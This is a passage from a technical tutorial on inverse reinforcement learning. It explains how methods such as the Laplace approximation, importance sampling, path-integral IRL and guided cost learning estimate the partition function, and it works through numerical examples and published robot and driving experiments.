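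Another shortcut, *receding horizon inverse planning*, does change the model. It treats the driver's next H decisions as noisy and assumes the driver takes the lowest-cost route after that. With H = 0 it reduces to maximum margin planning, with H = 1 to the action-level model, and with unlimited H to the trajectory-level model. With H = 10, it trained 70 per cent faster than the trajectory-level model and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may weigh nearby alternatives carefully and simplify the rest of the trip.

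In nine test cities, the share of driving routes predicted exactly was as follows:

| Model | Linear cost | Neural network plus a weight for every road segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-level | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Trajectory-level | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer cost function raised the accuracy of three of the four models by nearly 5 points, while the choice among those three changed accuracy by less than half a point. The trajectory-level model's lead over the action-level model in Pittsburgh had almost disappeared. The receding horizon model beat the next best model by 0.23 points, with a p-value of 0.051. Barnes and colleagues consider this p-value conservative because all the models were tested on the same trips.

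Some of the fitted weights have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave it a large reward. This reward improves route predictions by compensating for the map's error, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer the road.

Each destination still needs its own backward pass. In their August 2026 review, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai list these repeated passes as a main limitation of *recursive logit*, the transport researchers' name for the same model on road networks. They suggest reusing learned values across destinations, but warn that a neural network may predict individual turns well and still produce routes that fail to reach the destination. They also describe a newer method that avoids these passes by solving directly for the traffic flow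 on every road. However, different sets of routes can produce the same flows, so this method does not determine the probability of a particular route.

### The Laplace approximation

Dynamic programming over a grid quickly becomes impractical for robot arms because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of joints. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids the grid by considering only trajectories close to the demonstration.

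They assume deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps, so the starting state and the list of actions u determine the whole trajectory. Let c(u) be its cost, g the gradient of the cost at the demonstrated actions and H the matrix of second derivatives there. (This H describes curvature in the actions, unlike the Hessian in θ from the section on likelihood.) For nearby actions v, a second-order expansion gives

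c(v) ≈ c(u) + gᵀ(v − u) + ½(v − u)ᵀH(v − u)

Completing the square turns this into

c(v) ≈ c(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½(v − u + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(v − u + H⁻¹g)

Only the last term depends on v, and its exponential is an unnormalised Gaussian. If H is positive definite and u contains d numbers, the integral is

Z ≈ e^(−c(u) + ½gᵀH⁻¹g) · (2π)^(d/2) · |H|^(−1/2)

Dividing e^(−c(u)) by this cancels the demonstration's own cost and leaves

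log p(u) ≈ −½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term favours cost functions whose gradient is small at the demonstration. The second favours cost functions that rise steeply around the demonstration, so that nearby alternatives are much worse. For the seven-joint arm with 50 time steps, the 350-dimensional integral becomes a system of 350 linear equations. Solving it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of steps. Levine and Koltun reduced this to time proportional to the number of steps by treating the dynamics as linear near the demonstration.

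In simulation, their method learned good rewards for robot arms with two to eight links, whereas the grid-based maximum-entropy method was intractable with more than two. It also learned three driving styles from 13-second human examples. The aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, close to the 158.2 km/h of new human drives. The tailgating style was less accurate, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 km/h for the human drives.

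### Where the Laplace approximation fails

The approximation counts only the valley that contains the demonstration, which is a problem when there are several good routes. Suppose a robot passes a laptop at a sideways offset u, where 0 is directly over it, and the cost is

c(u) = u²/2 + θe^(−u²/2)

The first term is the cost of the detour, and the second is the cost of closeness. At θ = 3, the lowest-cost offsets are 1.48 on either side. Numerical integration gives Z = 0.45, but the Laplace approximation at one of these offsets gives only 0.21 because it leaves out the other side's contribution to the integral.

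Omitting a valley can also discard the evidence about a preference. Suppose the left side has a rug that adds w to the cost, and 90 of 100 people pass on the right. Under the full Boltzmann model, the odds of 9 to 1 give w = log 9, or about 2.2. Under the Laplace approximation, the demonstrations provide no information about w, because a small change to either path does not move it on or off the rug. For the same reason, the approximation is poorly suited to yes-or-no features, such as those in the cup-carrying task described at the start.

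Ignoring distant alternatives helps when people ignore them too. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route overall. In a simulated navigation task with such examples, their method recovered good behaviour, but the grid-based maximum-entropy method did not, regardless of how many examples it had. But if the examples are the best available overall, the Laplace approximation discards information.

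The approximation can also fail when a demonstration is not locally optimal. Suppose the person passes the laptop at an offset of 0.5 instead of 1.48. Under the full model with θ = 3, this is about half as likely as the best offset, so it is an ordinary error. But the cost curves downwards there, with a second derivative of −0.99, so the approximate integral is infinite and the logarithm of |H| is undefined. The approximation has a value only when θ is below 1.51, and that range excludes the true value.

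Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that increases the curvature everywhere, and double its weight until H is positive definite for every demonstration. The optimiser then gradually reduces this weight to zero. This provides a workable starting point, but without the feature every demonstration must again lie where the cost curves upwards, so in the example θ must still end up below 1.51.

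Muench and colleagues extended the approximation to two people who react to each other, such as a driver and a pedestrian, each with their own reward. Each person treats the other as a random part of the environment, and the same expansion gives both of them Gaussian choice probabilities. The result still describes only behaviour near the observed trajectories. If the pedestrian could have crossed before or after the car, at least two regions contribute substantially to the integral, and estimating both usually requires sampling.

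## Monte Carlo estimates from a fixed set of samples

When a sum has too many terms to compute, we can estimate it from a random sample of them. For the partition function, we draw m trajectories τ₁, …, τ_m from a *proposal distribution* q of our own choosing and divide each term by the probability of drawing it:

Ẑ = (1/m) Σ w_j, with w_j = exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

The number w_j is the *importance weight* of trajectory j. Trajectories that q produces often get small weights and those it rarely produces get large ones, which corrects for the uneven sampling. On average, the estimate is exactly right:

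E[Ẑ] = Σ q(τ) · exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) = Σ exp(−c(τ)) = Z

This requires only that q give every available trajectory some chance of being drawn. The cost need not be smooth, and there can be any number of good routes.

Putting Ẑ in place of Z in the loss and differentiating gives the estimated gradient for a linear cost:

f̄ − Σ w_j f(τ_j) / Σ w_j

This estimate is called *self-normalised* because it divides the weights by their own total. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) derived the version for any differentiable cost, including a neural network.

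Suppose we use a proposal that favours the near path in the mug example, with θ at its maximum-likelihood value of 1.905:

| Path | exp(−cost) | Proposal probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.055 | 0.8 | 0.068 |
| Middle | 0.104 | 0.1 | 1.041 |
| Wide | 0.082 | 0.1 | 0.821 |

The average weight is 0.8 · 0.068 + 0.1 · 1.041 + 0.1 · 0.821 = 0.241, which is Z, but no single draw comes close to this value. A draw gives 0.068 four times out of five, and otherwise gives more than three times Z.

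### Errors in log Z and in the gradient

In this three-path problem, the standard deviation of one weight is about 1.45 times Z. Averaging m draws reduces the relative error to 1.45/√m, so reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 210 draws.

The loss contains log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is not itself unbiased. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z

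so the estimate of log Z is too low on average. To find out by how much, write Ẑ = Z(1 + δ), where δ is the relative error. For small errors log(1 + δ) ≈ δ − δ²/2. The average of δ is zero and the average of δ² is 1.45²/m, or about 2.09/m, which leaves a bias of about −1.05/m. With ten draws, an exact calculation gives −0.12.

The gradient is biased too, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. With a single draw, the weight cancels, so the estimate of expected closeness is just the closeness of the path drawn. This estimate averages 0.84, the mean closeness under the proposal, whatever θ is. With ten draws the average is 0.47, still well above the true value of 0.40, and with a large number of draws m, the excess is about 0.43/m. An estimate that is too high makes gradient descent raise θ too far.

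The two biases are connected because the self-normalised gradient is the exact gradient of the estimated loss. The estimated loss is furthest below the true loss where the weights vary most. Minimising the estimated loss therefore favours values of θ under which the likely trajectories are those the proposal rarely produces.

### How many draws a sample is worth

A common measure of the quality of a weighted sample is its *effective sample size*:

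m_eff = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

If all the weights are equal, m_eff is m, and if one weight is much larger than the rest, m_eff is close to 1. In the mug example, it settles at 1/(1 + 2.09), or about 32 per cent, of m. This share depends on θ as well as on the proposal. For the same set of samples, m_eff would be about 62 per cent of m at θ = 0 and 25 per cent at θ = 3, so a set that is adequate when the optimiser starts may be poor when the optimiser finishes.

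Weights multiply along a trajectory, which makes Z much harder to estimate for long tasks. Suppose the robot makes ten independent choices, each among the same three paths with the same proposal. The effective share is then 0.32 to the tenth power, or about 0.00001. Estimating Z to within 10 per cent would take about eight million draws, although a computer could instead sum over all 59,049 possible routes.

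Continuous problems behave in the same way. The motion of the arm in the previous section has 350 dimensions. If the Boltzmann distribution over its motions is Gaussian, a Gaussian proposal that is 10 per cent too wide in every dimension has an effective share of about 0.5 per cent, and one that is 10 per cent too narrow has about 0.005 per cent. If the proposal is less than about 71 per cent of the right width, the weights have infinite variance, so it is safer to sample too widely than too narrowly.

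The best proposal is the Boltzmann distribution, as Finn and colleagues point out. Every weight then equals Z, so one draw is enough to estimate it. But sampling from this distribution requires knowing the cost, which is what the robot is trying to learn.

Effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is poor, because it doesn't account for trajectories missing from the sample. Ten draws from the mug proposal have about an 11 per cent chance of all being near paths. In that case, their weights are identical and the effective sample size is ten, the maximum, but the estimate of Z is 0.068 instead of 0.241.

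### When the sample leaves out a path

Missing trajectories can do more damage than noisy weights. Suppose that the person demonstrates the middle path and that the sample contains only near and middle paths, as about a quarter of samples of ten from this proposal do. Leaving out the weights, which are constants here, the estimated loss is

log(1 + exp(0.5 − 0.6θ))

This falls towards zero as θ grows, so the optimiser sends θ to plus infinity. With only middle and wide paths in the sample, the loss is

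log(1 + exp(0.4θ − 1))

and θ goes to minus infinity. In both cases the robot ends up preferring the path that was missing. With a huge positive θ the wide path has the lowest cost, and with a huge negative one the near path does. A path that is not in the sample adds nothing to the estimate of Z, so nothing stops the optimiser from lowering its cost.

The outcome is worse still if only the near path is in the sample and the demonstration is left out of the sum. The loss is then the difference between two costs, plus a constant:

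(1.5 + 0.4θ) − (1 + θ) = 0.5 − 0.6θ

It falls without limit as θ grows, so the objective has no minimum and no lower bound.

When Finn and colleagues estimated Z from small batches of samples, the objective often became unbounded, and they found they had to add the demonstrations to the sampled set. This works because Ẑ is then at least as large as the demonstration's own term. The cost in that term cancels the demonstration's cost in the loss, so the loss cannot fall below a constant. However, computing a demonstration's importance weight requires a value for q, and nobody knows the distribution that people's demonstrations come from. Finn and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the demonstrations and used its density.

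Adding the demonstration to the samples does not supply the missing alternatives. In the last example, it gives the same loss as for the near and middle paths. That loss has a lower bound, but minimizing it still sends θ to infinity. As with the full set of paths, the estimate is finite only if the features of the sampled trajectories surround the demonstrated average in every direction, which takes at least one more trajectory than there are features.

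### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling to learn rewards without a model of the dynamics. Their method starts from a baseline policy, which produces trajectories with distribution Q. It then looks for the distribution closest to Q, as measured by relative entropy, whose average features match the demonstrations within a tolerance. The solution, written for costs, is

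p(τ) = Q(τ) exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Suppose that the robot collects its samples by following some other policy π. The probability of a trajectory under either policy is the probability D(τ) of its chance events times the probability of its actions. If U(τ) is the probability of the actions under the baseline and π(τ) their probability under the sampling policy, the importance weight is

D(τ) U(τ) exp(−c(τ)) / (D(τ) π(τ)) = (U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(−c(τ))

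D(τ) cancels. The robot can run trajectories in the real world or a simulator and never needs to know how likely each outcome was. (The model still weights trajectories by the probability of their chance events, as the 2008 approximation does, so it has the same optimism about luck.)

The baseline is part of the model of the person, and it affects the inferred cost. Snoswell and colleagues showed that relative entropy and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning differ only in their reference distribution, and that they coincide if the baseline policy is uniform and all trajectories have the same length. If lengths vary and there are four actions at every step, each extra step divides a trajectory's probability under a uniform baseline policy by four, which is equivalent to adding log 4, or about 1.39, to the cost of every step.

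In the mug example, let the baseline assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the near, middle and wide paths. One demonstration of the middle path then gives θ = 3.98 instead of 1.905, because the baseline represents a strong habit of taking the near path, and a strong dislike of closeness is needed to explain the exception. At θ = 3.98, the wide path has the lowest cost. A program that samples from this baseline as its proposal q but doesn't divide by q fits the same model, whether or not its designer believes in the habit. Some methods deliberately omit these importance weights, which Finn and colleagues found makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent.

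Boularias and colleagues tested their method on a 50-by-50 grid in which moves often led to the wrong cell. It learned a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories. A maximum-entropy method that first estimated the dynamics from samples failed to learn that the goal was valuable. Boularias and colleagues planned with the true dynamics for both methods to test only the learned rewards. Ten random trajectories of 100 steps can hardly give an accurate estimate of Z, so learning a useful reward does not always require one.

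They also used human demonstrations of ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The method learned a reward with 290 features from ten recorded catches. Once it had 1,000 sampled trajectories, a simulated player trained on this reward caught the ball every time. The test was fairly easy, because one feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which was true of every demonstration, and the search for a policy started from slightly altered human movements.

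### Samples around each demonstration

Random actions almost never move a robot arm in a useful way, so they make poor samples. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) introduced *path-integral inverse reinforcement learning*, which samples near the demonstrations instead. The method requires each demonstration to be only locally optimal, and it penalizes the absolute values of the weights, which removes features that contribute little. They used it to learn how an arm should choose among the many joint positions that put its hand in the same place, and to learn costs for whole grasping motions. *Inverse optimal control*, a project page of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, shows a person demonstrating a motion by guiding the robot's arm by hand towards a flashlight.

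A related method, from Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, has a loss that is easy to write down. For one demonstration, with the scale of the noise set to 1, it is

log(1 + Σ exp(−θ·(f(τ_j) − f(τ_demo))))

where the sum runs over the sampled trajectories. There are no importance weights, so the density of the samples affects the answer.

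Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson explain in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC* that the path-integral method assumes every sample is worse than the demonstration it surrounds. If that is true, the data are separable and the loss above has no finite minimum, so the penalty alone determines the size of the estimated weights. If the assumption is false, the weights may be finite, but the demonstration isn't locally optimal.

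Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson faced the second problem when they applied the method to a probe that a person pushes between soft objects, some more sensitive than others. The demonstrations were slightly suboptimal, so before fitting the cost, the researchers replaced a demonstration with a random variation of it if the variation deformed every object no more than the original did. They also note that the method cannot learn how sensitive an object is if neither the demonstrations nor the samples touch it. To avoid this, their system chose which probe insertions to ask for, so that the demonstrations linked the objects in a ranking.

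Local samples, much like the Laplace approximation, miss trajectories far from the demonstration. Drawing more of them won't help if they all pass the laptop on the same side as the demonstration. In simulated navigation, reaching and peg-insertion tasks, Finn and colleagues found that more samples generally did not improve either the relative entropy method or the path-integral method, because all the samples came from the same distribution.

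### Candidate trajectories for drivers

On a highway, a designer can list a driver's main alternatives directly. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated about 30 candidate trajectories for each five-second scene. Each candidate ends in the current lane or a neighbouring one, at a speed within 5 metres per second of the present speed, chosen in steps of 1 metre per second. A polynomial curve connects the starting point to this end state. The estimate of Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over the candidates, with no importance weights.

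The demonstration is not in this sum, so the loss could fall without limit, as in the mug example. The squared penalty on the weights that Huang and colleagues added to prevent overfitting also guarantees that the loss has a minimum.

Their data came from 15 minutes of morning traffic on US Highway 101 in California. For each of 100 vehicles they cut the recording into 50 short scenes, learned a reward from 35 of them and tested it on the other 15. The features covered speed, comfort, distance to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and how much the driver forced others to brake. They measured the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable candidates:

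| Model | Average error in new scenes |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The models in the lower two rows are at a disadvantage because they make one prediction each, while the learned rewards are scored on the best of three. The comparison between the first two rows is fairer, and it supports fitting drivers separately.

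Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how the sampled set can distort the fit. To find the features of a candidate, they simulated the surrounding traffic. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths but slowed down if the driver got in their way. Switching this reaction off improved the fit to the training scenes, raising the average log-likelihood from −2.06 to −2.02. But the error in new scenes rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres with separate rewards and from 2.68 to 3.17 metres with a shared one.

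Huang and colleagues suggest that a biased partition function causes this. If other cars never brake in the simulation, many lane changes end in a crash, and their terms in the sum are close to zero. This lowers the estimate of Z and makes the demonstrations look more probable, although a real driver could have made those lane changes safely. A higher likelihood is therefore not evidence of a better cost function when the two likelihoods are computed over different sets of alternatives.

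They acknowledge that their candidates may not cover every manoeuvre, since a driver can also change speed and direction halfway through the five seconds. They also say the learned reward is somewhat tailored to scoring candidates, and that it is unclear whether an ordinary reinforcement learner could use it.

### Rebuilding the comparison set

A learner can add the trajectories that its current cost wrongly favours to the set of samples, instead of fixing the whole set in advance. Aghasadeghi and Bretl did this in 2011, starting with one simulated demonstration and 50 noisy variations of it. They fitted the weights, computed the best trajectory for those weights, added it to the set and repeated. They tested the method only on a point moving in a plane and described the results as preliminary.

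Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, did without the initial samples. Their algorithm starts with small arbitrary weights and uses an optimal-control solver to find the best trajectory under them. It compares this trajectory with the demonstration and computes a change to the weights that makes the demonstration more probable. Before accepting the change, it runs the solver again. The new trajectory has to be closer to the demonstration than the last one, either in its features or in its cost; otherwise the algorithm tries a quarter of the step. Mehrdad and colleagues added this check because, even when the demonstration has a high likelihood on a small set, some trajectory outside the set may be more probable.

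In the mug example, the algorithm could start at θ = 0, where the solver returns the near path. Comparing this with the demonstrated middle path increases θ. Once θ is between 0.83 and 2.5, the solver also returns the middle path, so there is nothing left to correct. The final value of θ within that range depends on the algorithm's step sizes and penalties.

When calculating the next step, the algorithm gives each old trajectory a weight of exp(−θ·(f(τ_j) − f(τ_demo))), where θ is the current estimate. Mehrdad and colleagues compare these with importance weights, but the weights come from rewriting the same sum in terms of the change in θ, and they don't correct for how often the solver produces each trajectory. In most of the experiments, the algorithm kept only the latest trajectory, which left two terms in the sum, too few for a serious estimate of Z. The procedure has more in common with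 the early methods that compared the demonstration with the planner's current best answer.

As a way of finding usable weights, it did well in simulation. A seven-joint arm had to reach a target among four boxes, with 37 cost features and a demonstration that the solver had computed from known weights. The table gives the true cost of the motion that each method's learned weights produced:

| Method | Trajectories used | Original task | Boxes and target moved |
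|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrdad and colleagues | 14 | 8.6 | 365 |
| Aghasadeghi and Bretl | 55 | 8.9 | 394 |
| Earlier path-integral method (2010) | 20 | 323 (missed target) | 380 (missed target) |
| True weights | – | 7.6 | 183 |

The new method took 22 seconds, compared with 51 for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's. On three simpler problems with a moving point, its trajectories had costs 1 to 19 per cent above the lowest possible. The algorithm failed to recover a good cost when Mehrdad and colleagues used the likelihood alone, without the acceptance check, the penalties and a step that also compares shortened versions of the trajectories.

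In the last column, where the boxes and target were moved, the learned weights produced a motion with twice the true cost of the best one. That motion avoided the boxes, whereas the true weights, which Mehrdad and colleagues had tuned for the original layout, produced a motion that hit them. The learned motion looks better to a human observer, but the difference shows that the algorithm did not recover the cost function behind the demonstration.

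## Sampling from a policy trained on the current cost

A fixed set of samples becomes less useful as the cost estimate changes. *Guided cost learning* (Finn et al., 2016) draws its samples from a policy and retrains that policy as the estimate changes.

### What the policy should minimise

The best proposal is proportional to exp(−c_θ(τ)), because all the importance weights are then equal. The robot cannot draw from that distribution directly, but it can train a policy to approach it. The distance to close is the relative entropy between the policy's trajectories and the Boltzmann distribution p_θ, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

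KL(q‖p_θ) = E_q[c_θ(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

The last term does not depend on q, so the policy has to minimise its expected cost minus its entropy. This is a standard reinforcement-learning problem and does not require knowing Z.

Without the entropy term, the policy would only minimise cost, and at θ = 1.905 it would always take the middle path. Every draw would then give an estimate of 0.104 for Z, whose true value is 0.241.

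Because the divergence cannot be negative, the expression also gives a lower bound on log Z, which is exact when q equals p_θ. Putting the bound into the loss turns maximum likelihood into a game:

min over θ, max over q, of (1/n) Σ c_θ(τᵢ) − E_q[c_θ(τ)] − E_q[log q(τ)]

The policy learns to generate varied, low-cost trajectories. The cost learner then raises the cost of those trajectories relative to the demonstrations. These two updates balance when the policy's trajectories match the demonstrations in every respect that the cost function can measure.

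### The two algorithms

Earlier methods solved a complete planning problem for every candidate cost. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost while it searches for a policy. The algorithm starts with a random policy or one fitted to the demonstrations. It runs the policy on the robot, adds the new trajectories to all the earlier ones, updates the cost, and takes one step towards a better policy for the new cost. After repeating this many times, it returns both the cost and the policy.

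The inner algorithm updates the cost by stochastic gradient descent. At each step it picks a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of samples, copies the demonstrations into the sample batch, and estimates the gradient. With a neural-network cost, each of the N demonstrations in the batch contributes the gradient of its cost multiplied by 1/N, and each sample contributes the gradient of its cost multiplied by −w_j/Σw.

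The controller's update comes from a 2014 method by Levine and Abbeel that needs no model of the robot. It fits a linear approximation of the dynamics at each time step to the latest trajectories and solves for the best controller under that approximation. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new controllers keeps each update small, because the linear approximation holds only near the trajectories that produced it. The limit also stops the controller from adapting too closely to a poor early estimate of the cost.

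### Samples from several policies

The stored trajectories come from many different controllers. Dividing each one by the probability under its own controller would give a correct average, but an unlikely draw from an old controller could dominate the sum. Finn and colleagues divide by the average probability under all k controllers instead:

w_j = exp(−c_θ(τ_j)) / [(1/k) Σ q_κ(τ_j)]

Suppose half the samples in the mug example come from the old proposal, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the near, middle and wide paths, and half from a newer policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. At θ = 1.905, a middle path drawn from the old proposal has a weight of 1.04 if we divide by its probability under that proposal, 0.1, and 0.42 if we divide by its average probability under the two, 0.25. Using the average raises the effective sample size from 49 to 76 per cent of the number of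 draws. The formula assumes that every controller supplied the same number of samples.

A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, did not understand why the demonstrations had to be added to the sample batch. The published version explains that without them the objective "can become unbounded", for the reason given in the previous section.

A second paper from the same year, by Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, gives a related reason. The estimate has a very high variance if the policy misses low-cost trajectories, and the demonstrations are low-cost trajectories by design. If half the batch consists of demonstrations, and p̃ is an estimate of their density, the weight becomes

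exp(−c_θ(τ)) / (½p̃(τ) + ½q(τ))

The current model p_θ can serve as p̃. The first term in the denominator is then exp(−c_θ(τ))/(2Z), so no weight can exceed 2Z, even if the policy gives the trajectory very little probability.

### Whether the weights can be dropped

Aghasadeghi and Bretl, and later Kalakrishnan and colleagues, left out the importance weights. Finn and colleagues tested the effect of this omission on a simulated point mass that travels to the origin. They generated 40 demonstrations from four known Gaussian distributions, one for each starting position, and measured the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one their method learned.

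The divergence, summed over 100 time steps, was 230.66 when the weights used the true density of the demonstrations and 272.71 when they used a density estimated from the demonstrations, so not knowing the true density did little harm here. The first result averages 2.3 per time step, slightly more than the divergence of 2 produced by shifting a one-dimensional Gaussian by two standard deviations, although Finn and colleagues call it very close to the truth.

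Without weights, the method found roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated the variance. The overestimate arises because a learner without weights, like the relative entropy method, fits the product q(τ)·exp(−c(τ)) to the demonstrations. Once the policy has converged to exp(−c(τ)), that product is exp(−2c(τ)). The learned cost is then half the true one, and a Gaussian policy trained on it has twice the true variance. The stored samples from earlier controllers would change the exact factor. When Finn and colleagues kept the weights but left out the entropy term, the average path was again similar, but the variance was zero.

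A safer way to do without weights is to replace log Z with the negative of the samples' average cost. The loss is then the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the samples. Its gradient is exact when q equals p_θ, but for a fixed policy and a linear cost the loss can fall without limit. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to update the cost after every new demonstration.

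Ghanem and colleagues justify it by proving that this difference plus a constant is an upper bound on the loss of guided cost learning if costs and sampling densities are bounded. The bound can be very loose. If the largest possible weight is e¹⁰ times the smallest, the constant leaves a gap of up to 8.6, and minimising the bound may not bring the learner close to the minimum of the original loss. A better justification is that the policy stays close to p_θ throughout training.

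Their experiments used one expert trajectory per task and 12 random seeds. The scores below are average rewards over all training episodes, with the expert's reward scaled to 1:

| Method | CartPole | MountainCar | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Cost difference, ordinary updates (ML-IRL) | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 0.65 |
| Cost difference, recursive updates | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

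The method in the middle row also leaves out the weights, and it did about as well as guided cost learning. The gains in the last row therefore probably come from the recursive updates, which use second derivatives of the cost, rather than from leaving out the weights. Ghanem and colleagues replaced each method's usual policy learner with the same planner, so the table does not show how the older methods perform as originally designed.

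### Experiments with a robot arm

Finn and colleagues first compared guided cost learning with the relative entropy and path-integral methods on the simulated navigation, reaching and peg-insertion tasks from the previous section. The costs were neural networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. Guided cost learning could generally learn harder tasks than the other two methods.

Networks of that size can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory:

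Σ [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]²

The other penalty is meant to make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration, on the assumption that the person makes constant progress towards a goal. The formula as printed, however, penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. Without the first penalty, the arm failed to insert the peg, so part of what the robot learned came from the designers' assumptions about the shape of the cost.

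They then used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, on two tasks that people demonstrated by guiding its arm. In the first, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. The researchers' hand-written cost made it move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations for each task, but the appendix gives 20 for the plates. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

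The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. The robot could locate the target cup only through features learned from camera images. Success is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and cost | Relative entropy method | Policy learned with the cost | Learned cost, optimised afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
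| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | 0% | – |

The affine cost, which is quadratic in the robot's state, was too simple for pouring. Finn and colleagues do not say how many trials they used to calculate these percentages, but the gaps between the methods are large. Guided cost learning also used slightly fewer robot samples to learn the cost, for example 90 instead of 100 for the plates.

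### A good policy from a poor cost

The 84.7 per cent figure measures the policy that was trained alongside the cost. When Finn and colleagues discarded that policy and trained a new one on the learned cost, only 34 per cent of the almonds reached the cup. A policy can do well with a cost that is right only near its own path. The original controller started close to the average demonstration and could move only a little at each update, after which the learner corrected the cost in the region the controller had just visited. A new optimiser runs without these small steps and corrections, so it can reach regions where nothing in the demonstrations or samples caused the learner to raise the cost.

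The 34 per cent also reflects a change of task, because the cost had to work for cup positions other than the one used to learn it. Finn and colleagues hypothesize that relearning the cost for each new position helps because the new samples show what separates success from failure there. An ICML reviewer had asked for a scientific justification for keeping the policy when the cost fails, and had asked whether the result would hold for other problems.

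The fair comparison between the learned costs is 34 per cent against the older method's 10 per cent, since both figures come from optimising a finished cost. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than from 10 to 84.7 per cent. On the plate task, the learned cost also worked for new slots, so the weakness does not affect every task. Keeping the policy is reasonable if the goal is only to pour the almonds, and Finn and colleagues recommend it for hard tasks, but the policy's success is little help in learning what the demonstrators cared about.

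### The same algorithm as an adversarial network

In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that each sample is real. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed that guided cost learning is a GAN in which the demonstrations are the real data and the policy is the generator, provided the discriminator has a special form.

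For data with density p and a generator with density q, the best discriminator is p/(p + q). An ordinary GAN trains a network to output this value directly. But the robot can calculate the density of its own policy, so only p is unknown. Replacing p with the Boltzmann model gives

D(τ) = (exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ))

The log-odds that a trajectory is a demonstration are −c_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). These are the log-odds of a logistic classifier in which −log Z is a trainable constant.

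The proof has three steps. Let μ be an even mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and let μ̃(τ) = ½exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z + ½q(τ) be the model's estimate of its density. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

This is the importance-sampling estimate with demonstrations in the batch. At this value of Z, the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to θ equals the derivative of the estimated likelihood loss, if we treat the denominators of the weights as constants. Finally, the generator's loss is

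E_q[log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ)] = E_q[c_θ(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

which is the policy's objective from the start of this section, plus a constant.

The equivalence holds for the *estimated* loss, which uses the current model as the density of the demonstrations. That density is wrong until θ has converged. In the mug example at θ = 0, the exact gradient is 0.4 − 0.679 = −0.279. If the policy matches the current model perfectly, the discriminator's gradient is half of that, because half of its comparison batch consists of demonstrations that it treats as samples from the model. This gradient has the correct sign and is zero at the same θ, so the bias slows learning but doesn't change the final θ.

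Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses an unrestricted discriminator. Yu and colleagues note that this discriminator's output tends to 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert, so we can't recover a reward from it. The special discriminator also ends at 0.5, but its formula includes q, so we can recover the cost, up to a constant, as −log q(τ).

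### Separating the reward from shaping

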